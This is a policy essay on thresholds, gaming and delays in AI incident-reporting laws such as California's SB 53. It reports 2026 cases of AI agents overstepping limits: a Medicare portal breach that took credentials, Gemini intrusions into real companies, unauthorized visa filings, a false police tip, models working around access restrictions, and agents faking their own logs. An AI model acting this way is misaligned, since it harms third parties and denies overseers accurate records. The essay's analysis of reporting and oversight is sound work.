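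Anthropic's proposals show how a threshold can be copied from existing law. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, gives no casualty figure. It defines catastrophic risk by "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends following SB 53. The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to congressional offices did contain a numeric threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law".

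Consistency is a secondary reason to reuse the number, because a developer that works in several states saves effort if all of them use one definition. But the draft bill uses the number for a different purpose. In California, it helps determine when a developer must file a report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The government could not block a model that was certain to kill 40 people but would do no other harm. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

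Nobody can forecast whether an attack would have 50 victims or 51, so the exact number means little in a test of future risk. It works as a rough order of magnitude, and a court would have to decide whether the danger was that large. Cimino noted that the threshold would not remove the government's other powers or a company's liability, and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz thinks the complaint that the thresholds are too high was always valid, and that the Hugging Face incident has made it easier to prove.

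### How numbers age

Even a well-chosen threshold can become a bad one if it stays the same. In 1984, federal regulators set the property damage threshold in the gas pipeline rule at $50,000. They left it there until 2021, when they raised it to $122,000 and tied it to inflation. By then, $50,000 was worth about $20,000 in 1984 money. Operators had to report smaller and smaller accidents, although no official had decided that they should. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions at American banks went unadjusted for even longer.

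The $1 billion threshold in the AI laws will lose value in the same way. With inflation at 3% a year, it will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, and about $335 million after 37 years, the time the pipeline figure went unchanged. The threshold of 50 victims doesn't shrink, so over those 37 years the damage that the laws equate with one victim would fall from $20 million to less than $7 million in today's money. This drift is fairly harmless for a reporting trigger, because it brings in more reports. If the same number limited the power to block a model, inflation would slowly widen that power without a vote.

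The scope threshold of 10^26 training operations is becoming outdated faster, and in the more dangerous direction. President Biden used the figure in a 2023 executive order, and the state laws later adopted it to identify the most capable models. It can do this only while capability depends mainly on the amount of computing. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California committee wrote that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", but warned that more efficient training could reduce the computing a dangerous model needs.

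Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A LessWrong forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A regulator therefore can't bring these models within the law by adding that stage to the total. One commenter there notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

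SB 53 requires incident reports only about frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to report an injury caused by an escaped Claude model below the threshold, even if the company had trained other models above it. None of the statute's incident triggers apply to a model below that single number, including those that need only one injury.

Lowering the number would help for a while. Anthropic's June framework suggests 10^25 operations, combined with a test of company size. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years.

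### Indexing, review and delegated power

Indexing is the easiest remedy. The legislature ties the threshold to a public measure, such as consumer prices, and it adjusts every year without a new decision. This works well for dollar amounts. Anthropic's framework would index its $500 million revenue test, and the states could do the same for the $1 billion figure. But indexing preserves any mistake in the original level, and there is no agreed index for how much capability a training operation yields. A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, would adjust automatically, but in the wrong direction. It would rise as the largest runs grew, and would stop covering older models that were no less dangerous than before.

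A scheduled review can deal with causes that no index measures. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the scope definitions by January 1, 2027, and it may propose criteria based on capability instead of computing power. The governor's working group had asked for this flexibility, including ways to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether". But the Department can only advise, and the threshold stays the same until the Legislature amends it.

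Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. The July version let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year. It listed what to consider, including whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for any threshold. But an Attorney General who concluded that smaller developers had become dangerous could only send the Legislature a proposal. In September, legislators removed the power to redefine the term, as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

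The opponents had a point, since companies plan training runs long in advance, which is harder when an official can change the law each year. But the EU has accepted that drawback to keep its threshold adjustable. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can amend that figure without a new act of parliament. An outdated figure does less damage when it is only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the figure.

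Delegating the power to change a threshold helps only if someone uses it. The pipeline regulators could have changed their $50,000 figure in any year after 1984, but they took 37 years to do so. A fixed review date, with indexing in the meantime, would have made the delay matter much less.

Federal law could make revision harder still by blocking the states. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill "remarkably rigid" because it would override state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would also block state laws about model development, but only for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An expiry date puts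 pressure on Congress to review the rules, though it may simply extend them.

California's threshold of 50 victims has none of these protections. The simplest fix would be to add the threshold to the Department of Technology's yearly review and require the Department to give a reason for the number it recommends.

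## Gaming near the boundary

Regular review can keep a threshold up to date, but it won't help if the people who report against the threshold adjust their figures. Gaming means changing how somebody counts, describes or records an event so that it stays on the favourable side of a threshold, while the harm stays the same. It takes four main forms:

- misstating the figure, as when a company counts 53 victims and reports 49;
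- splitting one event into several that each fall below the threshold;
- reclassifying the event as a kind that the rule doesn't cover;
- not looking, so that there is no figure to report.

A company that shuts down an agent after 45 injuries to avoid exceeding a 50-injury threshold isn't gaming the rule, because it has reduced the harm.

### How to detect bunching

Misstated figures often bunch just on the favourable side of the threshold. To detect this, an analyst estimates what a smooth distribution would look like near the threshold and compares it with the real one. Suppose companies record all their losses but must notify an authority only of those above $1 million. The analyst fits a curve to the losses well away from $1 million, which nobody had a reason to alter, and extends it through the range around $1 million.

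| Size of loss | Number the curve predicts | Number in the register |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8–0.9 million | 120 | 121 |
| $0.9–1.0 million | 110 | 160 |
| $1.0–1.1 million | 100 | 50 |
| $1.1–1.2 million | 91 | 90 |

In this invented example, 50 more losses than expected fall just below the threshold, and 50 fewer than expected fall just above it. Companies have probably understated about half the losses that belonged just above the threshold.

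Bunching also has innocent causes. People round a loss of $1.03 million to $1 million, and a manager whose costs have reached $980,000 may put off further spending. In *Effortless Perfection*, a study of Chinese air-quality figures, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) show how to separate real effort from false figures. A city that closes factories or bans cars can push its pollution below a limit, which causes some bunching. But nobody can control a day's pollution exactly, so real effort should not make the number of days drop suddenly right at the limit, and a sudden drop there suggests that the figures are false.

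This test would be hard to run under the American AI laws. The authority receives reports only of incidents above the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion, so it has no data on smaller incidents for comparison. Incidents above the threshold are also so rare that a gap just above it could easily be due to chance. The test could work on the costs of more frequent incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents, if developers kept a register of all of them.

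### Death ceilings and blue-sky days

In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province yearly ceilings on accidental deaths, and exceeding one could harm an official's chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling. In every category of accident, far fewer reported totals were just above the ceiling than just below it. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can hardly control a year's deaths precisely enough to finish just under a ceiling, so manipulation is the most likely explanation.

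Fisman and Wang also found larger falls in reported deaths where provinces added their own safety incentives for city officials. This may reflect safer workplaces and roads, but the same incentives give officials a reason to hide deaths, and the reported totals can't fully separate the two. Officials safely below the ceiling had a reason to report extra deaths, because a low total this year leads to a lower ceiling next year. Fisman and Wang looked for such over-reporting and found no sign of it.

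The evidence on air quality covers far more observations. China called a day a "blue-sky day" if its air pollution index was 100 or lower. Cities supplied the data themselves, and the number of blue-sky days counted towards their environmental grades. Under the rules for 2006–2010, a city with automatic monitors got the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified, and none if fewer than 30% did. In between, its score was 20 × (*p* − 30%)/55%, where *p* was the share of blue-sky days, so each extra day added about a tenth of a point.

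Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001–2010. They tested the measured concentrations of each pollutant rather than the published index, because the index formula itself creates jumps. About half the cities showed a jump at the blue-sky limit for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), but none did for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. This strengthens the case that cities manipulated their readings, since PM10 usually decided whether a day qualified and cities had little to gain from altering the other two.

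The suspicious readings also tended to come on days with little wind and good visibility. Low wind lets pollution build up, and good visibility makes a false figure harder to notice. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements to check the readings against.

Other sources report the same pattern. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a significant jump in the index at the limit, using data from 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the limit and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, estimated that 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false. In a year with 270 reported blue-sky days, that would be 11 to 45 days.

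Reclassification is harder to see in a distribution, because the event disappears from the data. In 2002, the economists David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that after Florida began grading schools on test results, schools classified more of their low-scoring pupils as disabled, which kept those pupils' scores out of the grade.

### Splitting cash deposits

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer who wants to avoid a report can split $27,000 in cash into three deposits of $9,000. The amount recorded for each deposit is accurate, so checking the deposits individually would not reveal the evasion.

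To counter deposit splitting, an aggregation rule requires a bank to add up the cash that one person deposits, or has others deposit, in a business day and report the total if it exceeds $10,000. Customers could still spread their deposits over several days or banks, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. This crime, called structuring, carries up to five years in prison, even if the money was legally obtained.

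Proving intent was difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. This made the crime easier to prove, but the law also caught people who had committed no other crime. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in 2017 and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Many of the people who lost money ran ordinary businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

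The aggregation rule applies only if the bank knows that the deposits belong together, so a bank that would rather not report has a reason not to find out.

### Crying wolf

Heavy penalties for failing to report can instead cause over-reporting. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models banks that must report suspicious transactions based on their own estimate of how likely each one is to be money laundering, rather than on a fixed sum. If an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, the government fines the bank, which can't prove that the transaction had looked harmless. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

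An invented example shows the same effect with AI incidents. Suppose a developer records 1,000 unusual events a year. Ten of them have a 30% chance of being serious, 90 have a 2% chance and 900 have a 0.1% chance. A report costs $10,000, so the developer reports an event when its chance of being serious multiplied by the fine exceeds $10,000. The authority can investigate 100 reports a year and can't tell from the paperwork which events are serious.

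| Fine for not reporting a serious event | Reports a year | Serious events among them, on average | Serious events the authority finds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| $1 million | 100 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

In Takáts's model, banks file the most complete set of reports when the fine is highest, but those reports lead to the fewest discoveries of money laundering. Takáts argued that American experience fits the model, since banks filed many more reports after penalties rose but prosecutions for money laundering did not increase. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them more selective.

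California's rule is unlikely to have this effect, because its fine is small and few events qualify. The federal FRONTIER Act could, because its daily fines might total $30 million if one doubtful event went unreported for a month.

### Gaps in the AI rules

No AI developer is known to have used any of the four forms to avoid an incident law. This is only mildly reassuring, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and keeps developers' reports confidential. Journalists and researchers have, however, documented late disclosure. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three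 companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in became public, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Since developers found them so quickly once they looked, they could probably have found them earlier, but that doesn't mean anyone had chosen not to look.

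Deliberate neglect is still possible, and the rules do little to discourage it. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, so a company with poor logs may never trigger it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn of a similar problem in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. If a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, they argue, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it unless the law sets minimum standards for it.

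Developers can reclassify incidents wherever the law makes an exception for tests, as SB 53 does for deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that this exemption arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. But the developer writes the description of the test. If it described every test as an attempt to elicit "any unsafe behaviour", it could claim the exemption for almost anything that happened during testing.

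A developer could also reclassify an event by blaming a person. Some of SB 53's provisions apply only if a model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the developer holds the transcripts that show what the user asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a file "whatever it takes", and the agent disables a hospital's network to reach it, injuring patients. The developer could attribute the injuries to the user's instruction instead of to a loss of control. That description would sometimes be fair, which makes dishonest uses of it harder to challenge.

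Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 leaves similar room for gaming. The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, but not if the main cause is a hostile source, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The distinction is sensible for engineers, who need to fix different things in the two cases, but it would also give a developer a reason to attribute an incident to a hostile source.

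Linked actions can be hard to count. During tests in May and August 2026, one of Anthropic's models couldn't load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed the applications together, but they could count as one incident, two or 20. Because the American threshold applies to a single incident, how actions are grouped can determine whether a harmful series of them is reportable.

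An honest developer may also start from a false record, because agents can fake their own logs. The agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of theirs.

### Defences and their costs

Independent data collection is the defence against gaming with the best evidence. In 2012 China announced a network of automatic monitors that send air-quality readings straight to the central government and the public. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported PM10 levels rose by about 35% once a city's monitoring became automatic, which suggests how much the older figures had understated pollution. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* links the same policy to earnings manipulation by companies, which may have been a side effect.

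For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent is a report from the victim. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. A live feed of data from inside the developer would reveal more, but it would also expose users' conversations and trade secrets, and attackers would have reason to steal it.

Audits are cheaper because they check only a sample. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that monitoring agencies could use tests like theirs to decide where to look. But auditors have to be unpredictable. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to study American areas where official monitors ran only one day in six, on a published schedule, and found that the air was dirtier on the other five days.

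Audits also need a penalty large enough to deter concealment. If hiding an incident saves a developer $5 million and an audit has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, only a fine above $50 million makes reporting cheaper than hiding. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. But a $50 million fine for an honest misjudgement would encourage developers to raise false alarms, so a law would have to reserve the large penalty for proven concealment and set a small one for mistakes.

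Requiring developers to keep records is the most direct remedy for not looking, because missing logs then become a violation in themselves. The October guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. But the guidance is voluntary, and full logs cost money to store and contain private data. Developers' logs also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, so no developer would have a record of an attack that used them. As Matias and Zhang note, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models of this kind could power a worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads".

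The obvious way to prevent splitting is to add related incidents together. The bank rule is easy to apply because it covers one customer and one business day. An AI rule might add up all the harm one model causes within 30 days from the same root cause, although developers would then argue about what counts as one root cause instead of what counts as one incident. To avoid the loophole in the bank rule, the duty should cover links that a developer ought to have noticed as well as those it knew about.

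Whether using several criteria helps prevent gaming depends on how many a company must meet before it has to report. If any one of six is enough, a company can avoid reporting only by keeping all six below their thresholds, which is difficult to fake. DORA usually requires financial companies to report only when they meet two criteria, so a company that has met exactly two can avoid reporting by bringing one of them just under its threshold. The two-criteria rule reduces false alarms but makes gaming easier. A legislature could keep that rule for doubtful events and let a single criterion trigger a report when it is far above its threshold.

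An authority could also publish the threshold of 50 victims but keep secret that it reviews every recorded incident with more than, say, 35, so that a company would gain little by stopping at 49. America's tax agency similarly uses a confidential formula to choose which returns to audit. The secret number can only be used to choose which incidents to review, since a company can't fairly be punished for crossing a line it had no way to know. It would also stop being secret as soon as an insider leaked it or companies worked it out from which incidents were reviewed.

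### Protecting those who report early

Both punishing concealment and protecting candour can lead to earlier reports. Candour is difficult, according to Hoefer, because a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know.

The White House has tried both approaches. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On November 12 the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers might describe attacks "without fear of legal consequences", as Reuters put it in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The agenda also included national reporting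 standards for AI developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

The task force then recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes protection for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from a French trade publication, describes advice not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out attacks. The CSIS account better matches Reuters' reporting on the November 12 meeting.

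If the protection is for victims, it could still help expose gaming by developers, because a hospital or bank that reports a break-in gives the authorities a second source of information. It would do little to make a developer report its own model. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), developers also had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, so the protection would reward voluntary reports without requiring any. Customers could still sue even if a federal agency were lenient.

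Protection also has a drawback, since a company with careless security might escape the consequences by reporting promptly. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, opposes a separate Senate proposal that would limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to act against them.

American aviation has a narrower safe harbour. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not enforce the rules. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar safe harbour for AI developers could cover near misses reported within a few days and exclude any company that had deleted its logs. Some developers would probably report every trivial event to be safe, so the office receiving the reports would need enough staff to sort them.

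## The delay between harm and its measurement

Even a developer that wants to report early has to find the incident first. In the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, finding it took longer than reporting it, which is awkward for laws whose deadlines start only at discovery. The path from a harm to a response has six stages:

1. occurrence, when the harm begins;
2. detection, when someone notices that something is wrong;
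3. attribution, when someone establishes that an AI system was involved;
4. counting, when someone measures the harm in victims, dollars or another unit;
5. report, when the measurement reaches an authority;
6. decision, when the authority chooses what to do.

The reporting lag is the time between an incident and its report, and a slow decision adds to it. The stages can overlap. A developer that discovers a break-in from its own logs detects and attributes it at the same time, whereas a victim may know about a break-in for some time before learning that an AI agent was responsible. Attribution is even harder for models that people run on their own computers, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model, not only the company that trained it.

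### Three incidents from 2026

| Incident | Happened | Found | Reported | Became public | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency that runs the portal | September 24 | Detection, up to 54 days |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test | May | By late July | To the three companies, date not stated | September 18 | Probably detection, about 7 to 13 weeks |
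| Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8, to the State Department | October 9 | Detection, at least 16 weeks for the first form |

The Medicare breach has the most detailed record. OpenAI had asked an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of the portal. It retrieved internal files but not individual patients' records.

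Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email. The public learned of it on the morning of September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News'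 *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

The Gemini intrusions happened in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The model's target was a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular says it told the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google publicly confirmed the intrusions seven or eight weeks later. That delay may have been as long as the time taken to detect them, but the detection time is uncertain because Google has given only the month in which the intrusions happened.

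Anthropic reported the visa applications fairly quickly once it had found them. It discovered them in late September and told the State Department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The White House task force responded to this disclosure by demanding incident reports, without naming a penalty. Same-day reporting would have saved between one and two and a half weeks, but the first application had already gone unnoticed for about four months.

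Victims don't necessarily notice sooner. On July 18 another Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, Hoefer notes; most of that delay was in detection.

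### Hurricane Maria's two death tolls

None of these incidents injured anyone, so there were no victims to count. When people die, counting can be the slowest stage of all.

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017. By December the official death toll was 64, and it stayed there until August 28, 2018, when the government adopted an estimate of 2,975 from researchers at George Washington University. The new figure was 46 times the old one and came more than 11 months after the storm.

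The official count covered deaths that doctors or medical examiners had attributed to the hurricane. It missed many people who died later because a power cut had stopped their medical equipment or because they couldn't reach a hospital. Their death certificates often gave only the immediate cause, such as heart disease or diabetes, and many doctors didn't know how to certify a death after a disaster.

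The researchers estimated excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would normally have occurred, so they did not have to rely on the certificates. From earlier years' records, and accounting for age, sex and season, their model predicted about 13,600 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. In fact 16,608 people died, an estimated excess of 2,975 (95% confidence interval 2,658 to 3,290).

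That interval leaves out the most important assumption, which concerns migration. About 8% of the population left the island during those months, and a smaller population would be expected to have fewer deaths. If the researchers had ignored the departures, their estimate would have been only about 1,200. Both estimates are far closer to the truth than 64, but only the one that accounts for the departures crosses a threshold of 2,000 deaths.

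A rough estimate was available much earlier. In December 2017, *The New York Times* compared daily death records with those of previous years and found 1,052 more deaths than usual in the 42 days after the storm. At that average rate of 25 a day, the fifty-first death would have come on the third day. The official count didn't pass 50 until late October. It never reached 100, the threshold in an earlier draft of SB 53, so a trigger at that level would have missed one of the deadliest American disasters in decades.

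Excess mortality could be used to estimate Hurricane Maria's death toll because the storm hit one island on a known date and raised deaths by about 22%. It could also work for an AI-run attack that shut down a city's hospitals. But it would not reveal 51 deaths caused by a chatbot across the United States, where about 250,000 people die each month and that total varies by hundreds through chance alone.

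### The arithmetic of delay

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. If harm doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown from *H*₀ to

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose an AI-driven worm is disabling medical devices, and the number of injured patients doubles every three days. If the reporting period starts at 50 injured patients and the developer uses all 15 days that California allows, the number will have doubled five times, to about 1,600, when the authority hears about the worm. It would be about 100 under the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, and about 63 under a 24-hour deadline.

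Lowering the threshold has the same effect as shortening the lag. If the threshold is *T* victims and the lag is *L* days, the number of victims when the report arrives is

*T* × 2^(*L*/*d*).

Halving *T* halves this number, as does cutting *L* by one doubling time. With a threshold of 50 and a lag of 15 days, the authority learns of the worm after it has hit 1,600 victims. It would learn at 800 if the legislature lowered the threshold to 25 or cut the lag to 12 days. To match a 72-hour deadline while keeping the 15-day lag, the legislature would have to lower the threshold from 50 to about three.

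Whether it is better to shorten the deadline or lower the threshold depends on how fast the harm grows. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours gains 14 days at any growth rate, while lowering the threshold from 50 victims to one gains *d* × log₂(50), or about 5.6*d*, where *d* is the time the number of victims takes to double.

| Harm doubles every | Growth in 15 days | Growth in 72 hours | Growth in 24 hours | Time gained by lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 |
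|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 33,000-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold | 5.6 days |
| 3 days | 32-fold | 2-fold | 26% | 17 days |
| 30 days | 41% | 7% | 2% | 169 days |

Shortening the deadline and lowering the threshold gain the same amount of time when harm doubles about every two and a half days. The shorter deadline gains more when harm grows faster than that, for example by doubling daily. When harm doubles monthly, the lower threshold gains more than five months and the deadline hardly matters. In practice, the lower threshold gains somewhat less than this, because a single injury is harder to notice and trace to a model than fifty.

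The formula also overstates the harm from some delays. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days. A harm that doubled every three days would double 18 times in that period, a 262,000-fold increase, but an epidemic or a computer worm would run out of targets well before then, or people would start to fight it. Other harms don't double. If a cyberattack kills 200 people in one night, even an instant report can't reduce that number, though it may help rescuers or prevent a second attack.

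Some incidents are over before anyone finds them. Gemini stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies' systems, and Anthropic's model had stopped submitting visa forms before the company discovered them. A faster report would not have reduced the harm in either case, but it could have helped others. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to incidents with other labs' models. Reporting a contained incident quickly matters mainly when someone else is about to make the same mistake.

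### Clocks, searches and first reports

The easiest change is to start the deadline at reasonable belief, as Illinois does, instead of at confirmation. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would not have been reportable under the American laws, but it shows how much earlier a report could be due. A 72-hour clock that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have run out on August 15, which was 26 days before the company sent its email. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI was waiting to complete its internal investigation, and a deadline that runs from confirmation would have allowed it to wait.

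An earlier clock would not shorten the 54 days before it starts, and it may even discourage a company from looking, so laws would also need to require regular searches. Very large searches are possible. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that Anthropic ran after its first incidents came to light. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. A filter like the first scan takes little compute, and a developer could run one every day. It would still miss whatever its designers hadn't thought to look for, and an agent that fakes its logs might evade it.

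The same Anthropic assessment describes an early report that was incomplete but correct about the incidents it included, which bears on the usual objection to fast reporting, that early reports are often wrong. Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents soon, so it used a quicker method for its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. On July 30 it announced three break-ins. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The larger search confirmed the first three. If Anthropic had waited for that search to finish before reporting anything, the public would have learned about them six weeks later.

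OpenAI's first message to Services Australia contained a more serious error. It said the company's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI's apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), corrected the account. Gibson's reproduction of the apology lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the first message might have left stolen passwords in use. OpenAI had sent that message 29 days after recording the breach, so the delay hadn't prevented the mistake.

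Both cases support a short first report with later corrections, which is roughly what companies commit to under the EU's code of practice. The first report could say when the incident happened, which systems it reached, whether it is continuing, and what the company has not yet checked. The last item matters because "no evidence of access" can mean either that engineers found nothing in the relevant logs or that they haven't examined them. The code's minimum of one update every four weeks is too slow for a fast-growing harm. A harm that doubled every three days would grow more than 600-fold between updates. Requiring companies to correct any important error within a day would be safer.

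Staged reports have drawbacks. Officials may act on a figure that turns out to be wrong, and the public may mistake a correction for a cover-up. Engineers also have to write reports while they are trying to stop the incident. These are good reasons to keep the first report to a page and not to punish honest mistakes in it, but they don't justify a 15-day silence. Someone also has to read the report, so a law should name a desk that is staffed at night and at weekends, unlike the inbox at Services Australia.

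### Estimates and earlier signs

An authority can also correct for data that haven't arrived yet, a technique epidemiologists call nowcasting. Suppose that in past outbreaks, the authority had received reports of 40% of a week's deaths by the end of that week. If it has 20 reports at the end of this week, its best estimate is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50 deaths. The method depends on knowing the usual delay. If the share reported on time could be between 25% and 60%, the estimate ranges from 33 to 80, and the authority can't tell whether deaths have crossed a threshold of 50.

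AI regulators have no such history. Detection alone took several weeks to several months in the 2026 cases, and most of the dates are approximate. For now, the better lesson from Maria is that a rough estimate can be much closer to the truth than an exact count of confirmed cases. A law could let either one meet the reporting threshold, because a mistaken report does little harm.

A trigger could instead rely on signs that appear before the harm. Shortly before the Medicare breach, the same OpenAI agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If software had paused the agent after that attempt and called an engineer, the breach might not have happened. According to Fortune, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior by the company's own models,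 which worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, a pattern the company calls "persistence".

Failed attempts are much more common than break-ins, so most alarms of this kind would be false. That would be tolerable if an alarm only paused a test, but not if it triggered a report to a government office. The company could instead report only cases where the engineer found that the agent had tried to get past a security control on somebody else's system.

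## Harms that build up from many small incidents

A reporting deadline depends on someone being able to discover an incident on a particular day. Some harms never produce such an incident, because they affect many people a little at a time and no single case looks like an emergency.

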